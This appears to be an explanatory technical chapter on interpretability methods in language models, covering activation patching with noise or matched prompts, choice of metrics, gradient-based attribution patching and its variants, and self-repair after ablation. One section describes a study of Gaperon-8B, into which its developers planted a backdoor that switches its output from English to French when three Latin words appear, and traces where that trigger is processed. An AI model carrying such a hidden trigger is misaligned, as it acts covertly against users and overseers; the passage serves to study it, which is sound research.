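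When the two prompts mirror each other, whether a patch counts as noising or denoising also depends on which prompt the researcher calls clean. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches 160 pairs of prompts in Qwen3-4B, with one prompt in each pair favouring the short term and the other the long term. Inserting short-term activations into the long-term run is noising if the long-term prompt is the clean one, and denoising if the short-term prompt is. Denoising with each prompt in turn as the clean one therefore covers the same patched runs as noising and denoising with one prompt always treated as clean.

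AND and OR gates also swap when the other answer counts as the behaviour. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only if components A and B both point to Mary, and "John" otherwise. This is an AND gate for "Mary" but an OR gate for "John", because either component pointing to John is enough. A is therefore necessary for "Mary" and sufficient for "John". The Qwen study reports the two directions separately because short-term and long-term preferences may not be represented symmetrically.

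### Gaussian noise or a matched prompt

Causal tracing hides the subject of a prompt with random noise instead of using a second prompt. Noise is easy to apply to any prompt because it doesn't require another subject of the same length. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method in 2022, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. They used causal tracing to argue that GPT models recall facts in early-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

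Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare noise with token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for similar ones. To test factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gives the right answer an average probability of 49%. They corrupted the subject with noise or token replacement, then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, several adjacent layers at a time.

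The map had a clear peak around layer 16 of 48 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a matched subject. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a matched subject, for every metric tested. Restoring a single layer gave a weak peak or none under either corruption, so the peak also depends on the window of layers restored. The conclusion that GPT-2 XL recalls facts in a narrow band of MLP layers therefore depends partly on the choice of noise.

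They suspect that noise contributes to the gap by giving the layers inputs unlike any from training. A matched subject may also contribute by introducing a competing answer. After the swap to Kinkakuji Temple, the layers outside the window promote "Kyoto", and a few restored layers have to overcome them. Noise hides the Eiffel Tower without introducing another landmark. Li and Janson's result for attention layers in the same model gives some support for this explanation, since hiding the subject with a fitted constant gave a higher peak than noise did. If the explanation is right, a flat map under token replacement doesn't show that the peak under noise is an artifact.

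For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by either replacing it with "Mary" or adding noise to its embedding. They restored each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn, averaged each head's effect over 500 prompts, and flagged heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The table gives the number of flagged heads in each class.

| Corruption and metric | Name Mover (of 3) | S-Inhibition (of 4) | Induction | Duplicate Token | Negative Name Mover (of 2) |
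|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement, probability | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 (one as harmful) | 2 |
| Replacement, KL divergence | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise, KL divergence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 (as harmful) | 2 |

These heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but every row omits at least two of the three Name Movers. The two corruptions give different results for only one head when measured by logit difference. They differ on more heads when measured by probability or KL divergence, and noise then makes one first-layer Duplicate Token Head look harmful. This head helps in the intact model, but its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, probably because a first-layer head reads the noisy embedding directly.

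Zhang and Nanda then looked at how noise affects the Name Movers' attention. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When "Mary" replaced the second "John", the pattern persisted with the two names' roles reversed. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

A model that can't tell which name repeats should produce a roughly even split, so that result isn't strong evidence of a malfunction. A second test gives stronger evidence. The S-Inhibition Heads largely determine where the Name Movers attend, so restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs should restore the answer. With replacement, the normalized logit difference recovered fully, to 1.04. With noise, it reached only 0.49, and the Name Movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise must therefore have disturbed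 something besides the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, though Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

The difference was greater on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. The researchers either replaced "45" with "01" or added noise to it. Measured by logit difference, each method identified five helpful heads, but only three heads were identified by both. Earlier, more elaborate studies had already found four of the five heads identified by replacement, but noise identified only two of those four. With noise, head 6.1 (layer 6, head 1) appeared harmful when measured by logit difference but helpful when measured by probability.

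Replacement sometimes localizes effects more sharply than noise does. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, while it did arithmetic. On addition and subtraction, the effects were up to four times as concentrated under replacement as under noise, while on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results from noise are illusory or inflated in general, but they recommend replacement whenever a matched prompt is available. One practical reason is that results from noise depend on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly weaker noise than the standard setting, the model can still produce the right completion.

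### Tests on larger models

Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and used only denoising. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared corruptions in both directions on Gaperon-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. During training, its developers planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French when it sees three Latin words (nine tokens). The measure was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

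Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with Gaussian noise. In 6 of the 10 cases they read, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. They reran the main measurements on 30 prompts, this time replacing the trigger's tokens with random common words such as "the" and "of".

Most results were similar across the corruptions. Restoring the residual stream at the last prompt token gave recoveries at layers 7, 15 and 31 that differed by at most about 3 percentage points between corruptions. The same was true of restoring only the last MLP block, which accounts for about 62% of the effect under noise.

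At layer 3 the recovery was 1% under noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the gap to the heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to gather information from the trigger's other tokens. In their account, noise damages those tokens too badly for restoring the last position to help, whereas common words leave enough coherent context for the restored signal to get through. This resembles an AND gate, since the restored vector and a usable context are both needed. Noise gave a much lower estimate than common words at layer 3, although they conclude that it inflates estimates for early layers. It made the signal's arrival at the last token look more abrupt, with almost no recovery at layer 3 and nearly full recovery by layer 7.

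Noising also pointed to a problem. Inserting the corrupted vector at the last token removed about 95% of the preference for French when the corruption used common words, but more than 100% when it used noise, at every layer. A figure above 100% means the patched model had an even weaker preference for French than the corrupted model, so the noisy vector was pushing the output away from French as well as removing the trigger's signal.

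*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) still uses the standard noise, at three standard deviations, to study how irrelevant context misleads Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to four models, including two that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. All four show a site in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as GPT-2 XL did under noise, and a later site at the answer position where attention dominates.

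It is less certain which components make up the early site. In the 2026 study, Qwen's early site is mainly in the MLP blocks, with a secondary contribution from early attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall concentrates in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Llama models, but in early attention layers in Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Given what Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL, it would be worth repeating these maps with matched subjects before treating either location as a property of the models.

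### Which token to corrupt

When a prompt has several key tokens, the choice of which to corrupt can change which heads appear important. In the IOI experiments above, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and found mostly S-Inhibition Heads. They then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, either with noise or by swapping in two unrelated names.

| Corrupted tokens | Helpful heads flagged (replacement, logit difference) |
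|---|---|
| Second "John" | One Induction Head, three S-Inhibition Heads, one Name Mover |
| First "John" and "Mary" | All three Name Movers and no other heads |

Both Negative Name Movers appeared on the map in each case. With logit difference as the metric, noise and replacement gave the same result for the first "John" and "Mary".

This is probably because the corrupted prompts contain different names. If the corrupted prompt reads "John and Mary … Mary", both names are present, and only the information about which one repeats is wrong. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads corrects that information, so the Name Movers can copy "Mary" from the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt reads "Alice and Bob … John", it doesn't contain "Mary". Restored S-Inhibition Heads could direct the Name Movers to the right position, but the name there would be "Bob", so "Mary" could come only from the Name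 Movers' own clean outputs.

This is another AND gate, whose inputs are where to look and what is there. Denoising detects whichever input the corruption damaged, so an experiment with only one of these corruptions would make IOI look confined to one stage of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions when the task allows it.

### How the metric redraws the map

The metric can make the same set of patches look more or less concentrated. Return to the prompt with a logit difference of 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and suppose that four heads account for the whole gap. Restoring the first adds 3.5, and restoring any of the other three adds 1.5. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, the share of the lost performance that each patch recovers is:

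| Metric | First head | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 44% | 19% |
| Probability of "Paris" | 61% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

Each head makes a fixed contribution, which the logit difference reflects. Probability is a nonlinear function of the logits, so the same logit change affects it more when the answers are near an even split. Accuracy changes only when the answer crosses the threshold, so the one head that causes the crossing gets all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences for this reason. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but the effect of that amount on the probability depends on everything else in the run.

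Zhang and Nanda found such a distortion in GPT-2 XL. They patched windows of five MLP layers at every token of the factual prompts, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced with another, the last subject token has more than four times the effect of the middle ones measured by probability, but only about 1.2 times measured by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the last token has less effect than the middle ones. The evidence that GPT-2 XL recalls facts at the last subject token is therefore much stronger when measured by probability. The table also shows that noise gave a higher peak across layers than replacement did, but a less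 dominant last token.

Dividing by a small probability can distort a map even more. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J reported an extremely sharp peak using its own metric, and Zhang and Nanda reproduced that peak. Part of the metric divides the gain in the right answer's probability by its probability in the corrupted run. That probability is usually tiny after token replacement, so dividing by it greatly magnifies modest differences between layers.

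Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that hurt the answer. In the IOI experiment with the second "John" replaced, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for flagging a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, which would bring the probability almost to zero. One of the two Negative Name Movers lowered it by only 0.022, so the researchers would have missed that head using probability alone.

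Noise left the probability of "Mary" at 0.13, which gave it more room to fall, and both Negative Name Movers were detectable by probability. When the researchers replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable this way, although logit difference still revealed both.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can rise only because the wrong answer has become less likely. Suppose a patch breaks the model, so that all tokens get nearly the same logit. The logit difference then moves from −3 to about 0, and the score is about 3/8, or 0.38, although the patch supplied no information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this. The risk is greatest in denoising with a matched prompt, because the corrupted model starts out strongly favoring the wrong answer.

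Log-probability, the logarithm of the right answer's probability, avoids this false positive, but it hardly changes once the right answer is already the model's top guess, and it can't distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" from one that promotes every name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes little extra compute after the patched run, and when the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* similarly scores patches by logits, and uses probabilities only to measure how strongly the last layers suppress the right count.

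## Estimating patches with gradients

Activation patching takes one run of the model for every part it tests. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the small parts of large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effects of all the patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. The estimates are much more accurate for some kinds of part than for others, so relying on them can change where a behaviour appears to be.

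### The first-order estimate

Let m(a) be the metric, such as the logit difference, when one component outputs a and the model is otherwise running on the clean prompt. Suppose that the component outputs a on the clean prompt and b on the corrupted one. Noising replaces a with b, and the true effect is

effect = m(b) − m(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion treats m as if it were linear around the clean value:

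m(b) ≈ m(a) + (b − a) · ∇m(a)

The gradient ∇m(a) lists how fast the metric changes with each coordinate of the component's output, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives the attribution patching formula:

estimate = (b − a) · ∇m(a)

For example, if a = (2, 1), b = (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the change b − a is (−1, 2) and the estimate is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9.

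The clean run gives a for every component, the corrupted run gives b, and one backward pass through the clean run gives every gradient. The amount of computation is therefore the same for ten components as for a billion. To estimate denoising, a researcher swaps the two prompts and takes the gradient in the corrupted run. The formula is approximate because attention, activation functions and normalization make the metric nonlinear in the component's output.

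### Saturation

Suppose the metric is min(a, 1), where a is a component's output, and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted output lowers the metric from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the component looks irrelevant even though the metric depends only on it.

Denoising gives an error in the other direction. The gradient at the corrupted value is 1, so the estimate is (3 − 0) × 1 = 3, three times the true effect of 1.

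Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for explaining predictions, replaces the gradient at one end with its average along the straight path between the two values. From 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. The full average is always exact for a metric like this one, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few sampled points. Five evenly spaced points (2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3) give −1.2 here, and ten give −0.9.

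Attention weights saturate in much the same way. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 6 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.998 and 0.002. If the corrupted prompt lowers the first score to 0, the weight on that position drops by almost 0.5. But the gradient at the clean point is only about 0.0025 per unit of score, so the linear estimate of the drop is 0.015, more than thirty times too small.

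KL divergence from the intact model is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero for every part. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that attribution patching cannot work with this metric, and they use task-specific metrics instead.

### Cancellation

A component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later components can have opposite signs. For example, a patch might change the metric by −1 directly and by +0.9 through a later layer, for a total of −0.1. If the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect but 11% too high for the indirect effect, at +1.0, the estimated total is 0. This small error hides the whole effect because the true total is much smaller in magnitude than either term.

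Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component that raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0. Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues both take absolute values before averaging so that such components aren't missed. The score then measures the size of a component's effect but not its direction, so a Name Mover Head and a Negative Name Mover Head with effects of the same size would get the same score.

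### Edge attribution patching and its successors

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, scores the connections between components. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
2. Run a backward pass through the clean run and store the gradient of the metric with respect to each component's input.
3. For each connection from an earlier component to a later one, take the dot product of the change in the earlier one's output and the gradient at the later one's input.
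4. Take absolute values, average over prompt pairs and keep the k connections with the highest scores.

EAP fixes neither failure. Hanna and colleagues addressed saturation in 2024 with EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the method as averaging the gradient over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Each point requires another run, but one run covers every component. Averaging also gets around the flat point of KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero partway along the line. A drawback is that the blended inputs do not correspond to any real text.

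Kramár and colleagues made two changes to attribution patching to create AtP\*. One deals with saturated attention. An attention head takes the dot product of a query vector from the position it writes to and a key vector from each position it reads, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights. AtP\* substitutes the corrupted query or key, recomputes the softmax exactly, and uses the gradient only for the steps after the attention weights. In the example above, this would give the fall of almost 0.5. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two runs of the model.

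The other change, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct estimate of −1, and blocking any other gives 0. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute values by the number of layers minus one, so the score is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is close to the true size of 0.1 by coincidence, but any score well above zero can keep the component from being missed.

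*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and the same amount of compute as attribution patching, but replaces the gradient with a substitute from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that traces a prediction back through a network by fixed rules. The rules make nonlinear steps linear by treating part of each step as a constant: the attention weights in a head, the scaling factor in normalization, and the ratio of output to input in an activation function.

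For min(a, 1) at a = 3, the ratio is 1/3, and −3 × 1/3 gives the correct −1. The method is still an approximation. If the corrupted value were 0.5 instead of 0, it would give −0.83 when the true effect is −0.5. Because attention weights are held fixed, the method also assigns no effect to a component that acts only by changing where later heads attend. The S-Inhibition Heads of GPT-2 small work largely this way.

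| Method | Change to attribution patching | Extra cost per prompt pair | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Scores connections instead of components | Almost none | Neither |
| EAP-IG | Averages the gradient between the two inputs | A forward and a backward pass for each point | Saturation |
| AtP\* | Recomputes attention weights, and blocks one layer at a time | Under two forward passes, plus one backward pass per layer | Saturated attention and cancellation |
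| RelP | Replaces the gradient with fixed propagation rules | None | Misleading gradients through nonlinear steps |

### Agreement with real patching, by unit

Kramár and colleagues compared estimates with real patches on open Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts included IOI sentences, a prompt that required recalling which country a city is in, and a pair of unrelated texts. Attribution patching found the parts with the largest effects using less compute than any alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of parts together. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated texts.

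Many of its worst misses were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights, as expected from saturation. Recomputing the softmax removed most of these misses. Among neurons, GradDrop recovered the most serious misses. The three largest neuron misses had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effect. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects explains the first two well, but the neuron with no direct effect must have been missed for another reason, perhaps because two indirect effects cancelled.

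The estimates were notably worse on IOI when the real patches used denoising, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation. The overestimate in the min(a, 1) example may be part of the reason, since a denoising estimate uses the gradient at the corrupted value. Kramár and colleagues compared only the order of the parts by effect size, so their results don't show how close the estimated sizes were to the real ones.

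Larger units are harder to estimate, and normalization is one reason. Suppose that the model only rescales a vector to length 1 and that the clean vector is (1, 0):

- If the corrupted vector is (0, 1), the true output is (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1). Holding the scaling factor constant gives the right answer.
- If the corrupted vector is (0.5, 0), the true output is still (1, 0), and the linear estimate is right. Holding the scaling factor constant gives (0.5, 0).

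Patching one head usually changes the residual stream only slightly, whereas patching the whole stream can turn it in a new direction, as in the first case. Fixed scaling should therefore help most with large units. Results from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, who compared RelP and attribution patching with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models, fit this expectation. RelP outperformed attribution patching by a wide margin on the residual stream and MLP outputs, but by less on attention outputs.

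For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. A correlation depends heavily on the largest values, so a few badly estimated blocks could produce the low figure. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP block was one of the places where attribution patching was least reliable.

Estimates for connections can be poor too. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patches on a Python docstring completion task and found that they accounted for about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. For the worst outliers, the metric levelled off on the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, which is consistent with partial saturation.

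### Size of the errors, and where they occur

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured errors in size as well as order, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They started from the next term of the Taylor expansion, which depends on the curvature of the metric. With δ = b − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at a,

error ≈ ½ · δᵀHδ

Adding this term corrects the estimate but requires an extra backward pass for each component. When the corrupted value is far from the clean one, the method divides the path between them into several steps and applies the correction at each.

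The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. Zhang and Wang judged integrated gradients infeasible for the 8-billion-parameter model because their version averages over a separate path for each head and would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
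|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44% | 34% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53% | 51% | 49% | – |

Errors were largest on factual recall, and no correction helped much there. The way the prompts were corrupted may have contributed, along with the task itself. Zhang and Wang swapped names in the IOI prompts but replaced a token with a random one in the other two tasks, which probably moves activations further from their clean values. In Pythia-410M, a single correction step made the IOI estimates much worse, because the change in activation was too large for the expansion to be accurate.

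A correction at the clean point can't fix every case of saturation. In the min(a, 1) example, the gradient and curvature are both 0 at a = 3, so a one-step correction would leave the estimate at 0.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds, not to the activation function at the patched part. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the part alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). If they are right, fixes like the recomputed softmax in AtP\* are incomplete. But they left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works on different units, so it's unclear how much error AtP\* would leave.

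They also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A higher score means a less reliable estimate. In Pythia-410M, the score on IOI was highest in layers 11 to 15, where the errors were also largest. These layers contain the IOI circuit, so the estimates were least reliable in the layers that matter most for localization.

In GPT-2, head 4.11, part of the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Keeping the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have recovered 19 of the true top 20 and missed head 4.11. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the warning level of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

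In Pythia-410M, a warning threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Better patches or better circuits

Researchers often use these estimates to choose a circuit, but the method that best matches real patching may not choose the best one. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that removes connections one at a time by real patching, on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out. EAP recovered those circuits better on two of the three, despite its weak match with real patches on docstrings. Choosing a circuit requires only that the important connections rank above the others, so errors in the size of the estimates may matter little. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections did better than EAP alone. Syed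 and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, which adds noise to these comparisons.

Mueller and colleagues set up the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare such methods on common tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG that averages over blended inputs has the best average performance on the benchmark, and that other gradient methods remain competitive. A method that does well on the benchmark can still give inaccurate scores for single components. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which was designed with circuit faithfulness in mind, and found its estimates for heads significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons.

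### Variation between inputs and runs

Méloux and colleagues (2025) treated EAP-IG as a statistical estimator and found that its scores vary widely across inputs and that its results also change with prompt wording and the method's settings. A circuit found with one small set of prompts may therefore partly reflect which prompts happened to be sampled. The circuit can also depend on the choice of method, since the EAP-IG and RelP circuits that Li and Subramani extracted for the same task had little in common.

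Some of the variation may be real, because a component can matter on one prompt and not on another. It also occurs without gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC, which uses real patches, three times on the same kind of copying prompt and got different circuits, although the circuits worked about equally well in place of one another.

Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation but not errors that repeat across prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) observed that a few components in GPT-2 account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They propose actually patching a few well-chosen components, then using the errors measured on those components and on earlier prompts to correct the other estimates. For instance, if a head's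 estimate has been about 0.3 too low on earlier prompts, the method would add about 0.3 to its next estimate.

### Checking the shortlist

Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter. A researcher ranks all parts by estimated effect and then actually patches the top ones, which reveals any whose effects were overestimated. Parts ranked too low because their effects were underestimated are never patched, so the remaining errors tend to make a behaviour look more concentrated than it is.

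To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the parts below the cut-off. For each part, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't, and a statistical test on the difference gives an upper bound on the largest effect the shortlist could have missed. The bound assumes that the effects of different parts roughly add up. It also covers only the effect of patching one part at a time, so redundant parts could each fall below it and still matter together.

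## How the rest of the network compensates for an ablation

Redundancy can hide an important part from any test that changes one part at a time. Suppose that two heads both supply the right answer. Each outputs 1 normally and 0 after ablation, and the rest of the model returns max(h1, h2). Ablating either head leaves the output at 1, so each appears to have no importance, but ablating both lowers the output to 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that counterfactual tests generally fail to capture several causes when each is sufficient by itself. (In circuit terms, the two heads form an OR gate.)

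The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, gives both heads credit. It removes the heads in every possible order and averages the loss that each one causes at its turn:

| Order of removal | Loss when h1 goes | Loss when h2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| h1, then h2 | 0 | 1 |
| h2, then h1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Computing exact Shapley values for 144 heads would require the loss for each of 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, so in practice researchers have to sample. Two heads also each score one half whether both do the same job or one does it while the other is an inactive backup, because the losses are the same in both cases.

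### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to measure what a component does. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the component's activation and lets all later components respond. The direct effect is the change when the researcher also holds every other component at its clean value. If the final normalization factor stays fixed, a component's direct effect on a logit is the change in that component's term in the sum that makes up the logit.

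Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A value above 0.5 would mean that the ablation raised the logit. A negative value for a helpful head means that later components performed worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as repair.

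The same amount of self-repair can arise in two ways:

- Erasure: a head adds 1 to the logit, and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3.
- Takeover: a head adds 1 to the logit, and a later head adds nothing. Ablating the first head makes the later one add 0.7, so the logit again falls by 0.3.

Self-repair is 0.7 in both cases. Under erasure, the intact model gained only 0.3 from the head, so the ablation fairly measures the head's value and the direct effect overstates it. Under takeover, the head supplied 1, so the ablation understates its value. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the later components' contributions before and after the ablation.

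### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The eight Backup Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit are the best-known case of heads taking over from ablated ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three Name Mover Heads and found that the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

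To check that the backups cause the recovery, they ablated the Name Movers again and froze the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half the drop expected from the rise in the backups' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated in turn. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. One-at-a-time ablation therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, the Name Movers because other heads compensate for their loss and the backups because they contribute little while the Name Movers are intact.

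The IOI circuit also shows reduced erasure. Its Negative Name Movers lower the correct name's logit less when the Name Movers are ablated. Callum McDougall and colleagues explained why in 2023 for one of these heads, which lowers the logit of a token from the context when the model is already predicting it. They called this copy suppression. Ablating the Name Movers weakens the prediction, so the head suppresses it less.

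### Self-repair in whole layers and in single heads

McGrath and colleagues ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model one at a time, using 1,209 factual prompts and replacement values from other prompts. In their examples, ablating an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's top prediction, which they called the Hydra effect. The other attention layers hardly changed, while late MLP blocks that normally suppress the top prediction suppressed it less.

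At middle depths, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers contributed considerably more after early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the compensation came from MLP blocks that erased less.

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models, and looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect didn't predict the loss from ablation.

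They then split self-repair into changes in the direct effects of later heads, changes in the direct effects of later MLP blocks, and a remainder due to the final normalization step. Normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, with the figure for each token limited to between 0% and 100%, and they treat this as only a rough indication. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. If total repair were 60% of the direct effect, for example, normalization would account for half of the repair. They give no comparable averages for the heads and MLP blocks.

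Within the MLP blocks, a few neurons did much of the repair on any one token. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of the top neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers of a given head on more than 16% of tokens. Repair therefore looks concentrated in a few neurons for a single prediction but spread across many neurons when a head is ablated over many texts.

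### How LayerNorm repairs an ablation

Before computing logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. This step, called LayerNorm (or RMSNorm in a simpler version), can produce self-repair without any later head or neuron changing its output:

1. Several components usually promote the same token, so a helpful head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream.
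2. Ablating the head makes the stream shorter, and S falls to a smaller value S'.
3. The model divides everything that remains by S' instead of S, which enlarges every remaining contribution by the ratio S/S'.

Rushing and Nanda write the result for a head with nothing after it but this step as

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. The first term is the gain from enlarging the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's own contribution. The same formula holds for a logit difference.

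For example, suppose the logit difference is 4 and zero-ablating a head shortens the stream by 5%, so that S/S' is about 1.053. If the head contributed 0.4, the new logit difference is 3.6 × 1.053 = 3.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.4 because rescaling offsets nearly half of the loss. If the head contributed only 0.1, the new logit difference is 3.9 × 1.053 = 4.11, so removing a helpful head raises it. This happens whenever removing the head shortens the stream by a larger fraction than the head's share of the logit difference, here 5% against 2.5%.

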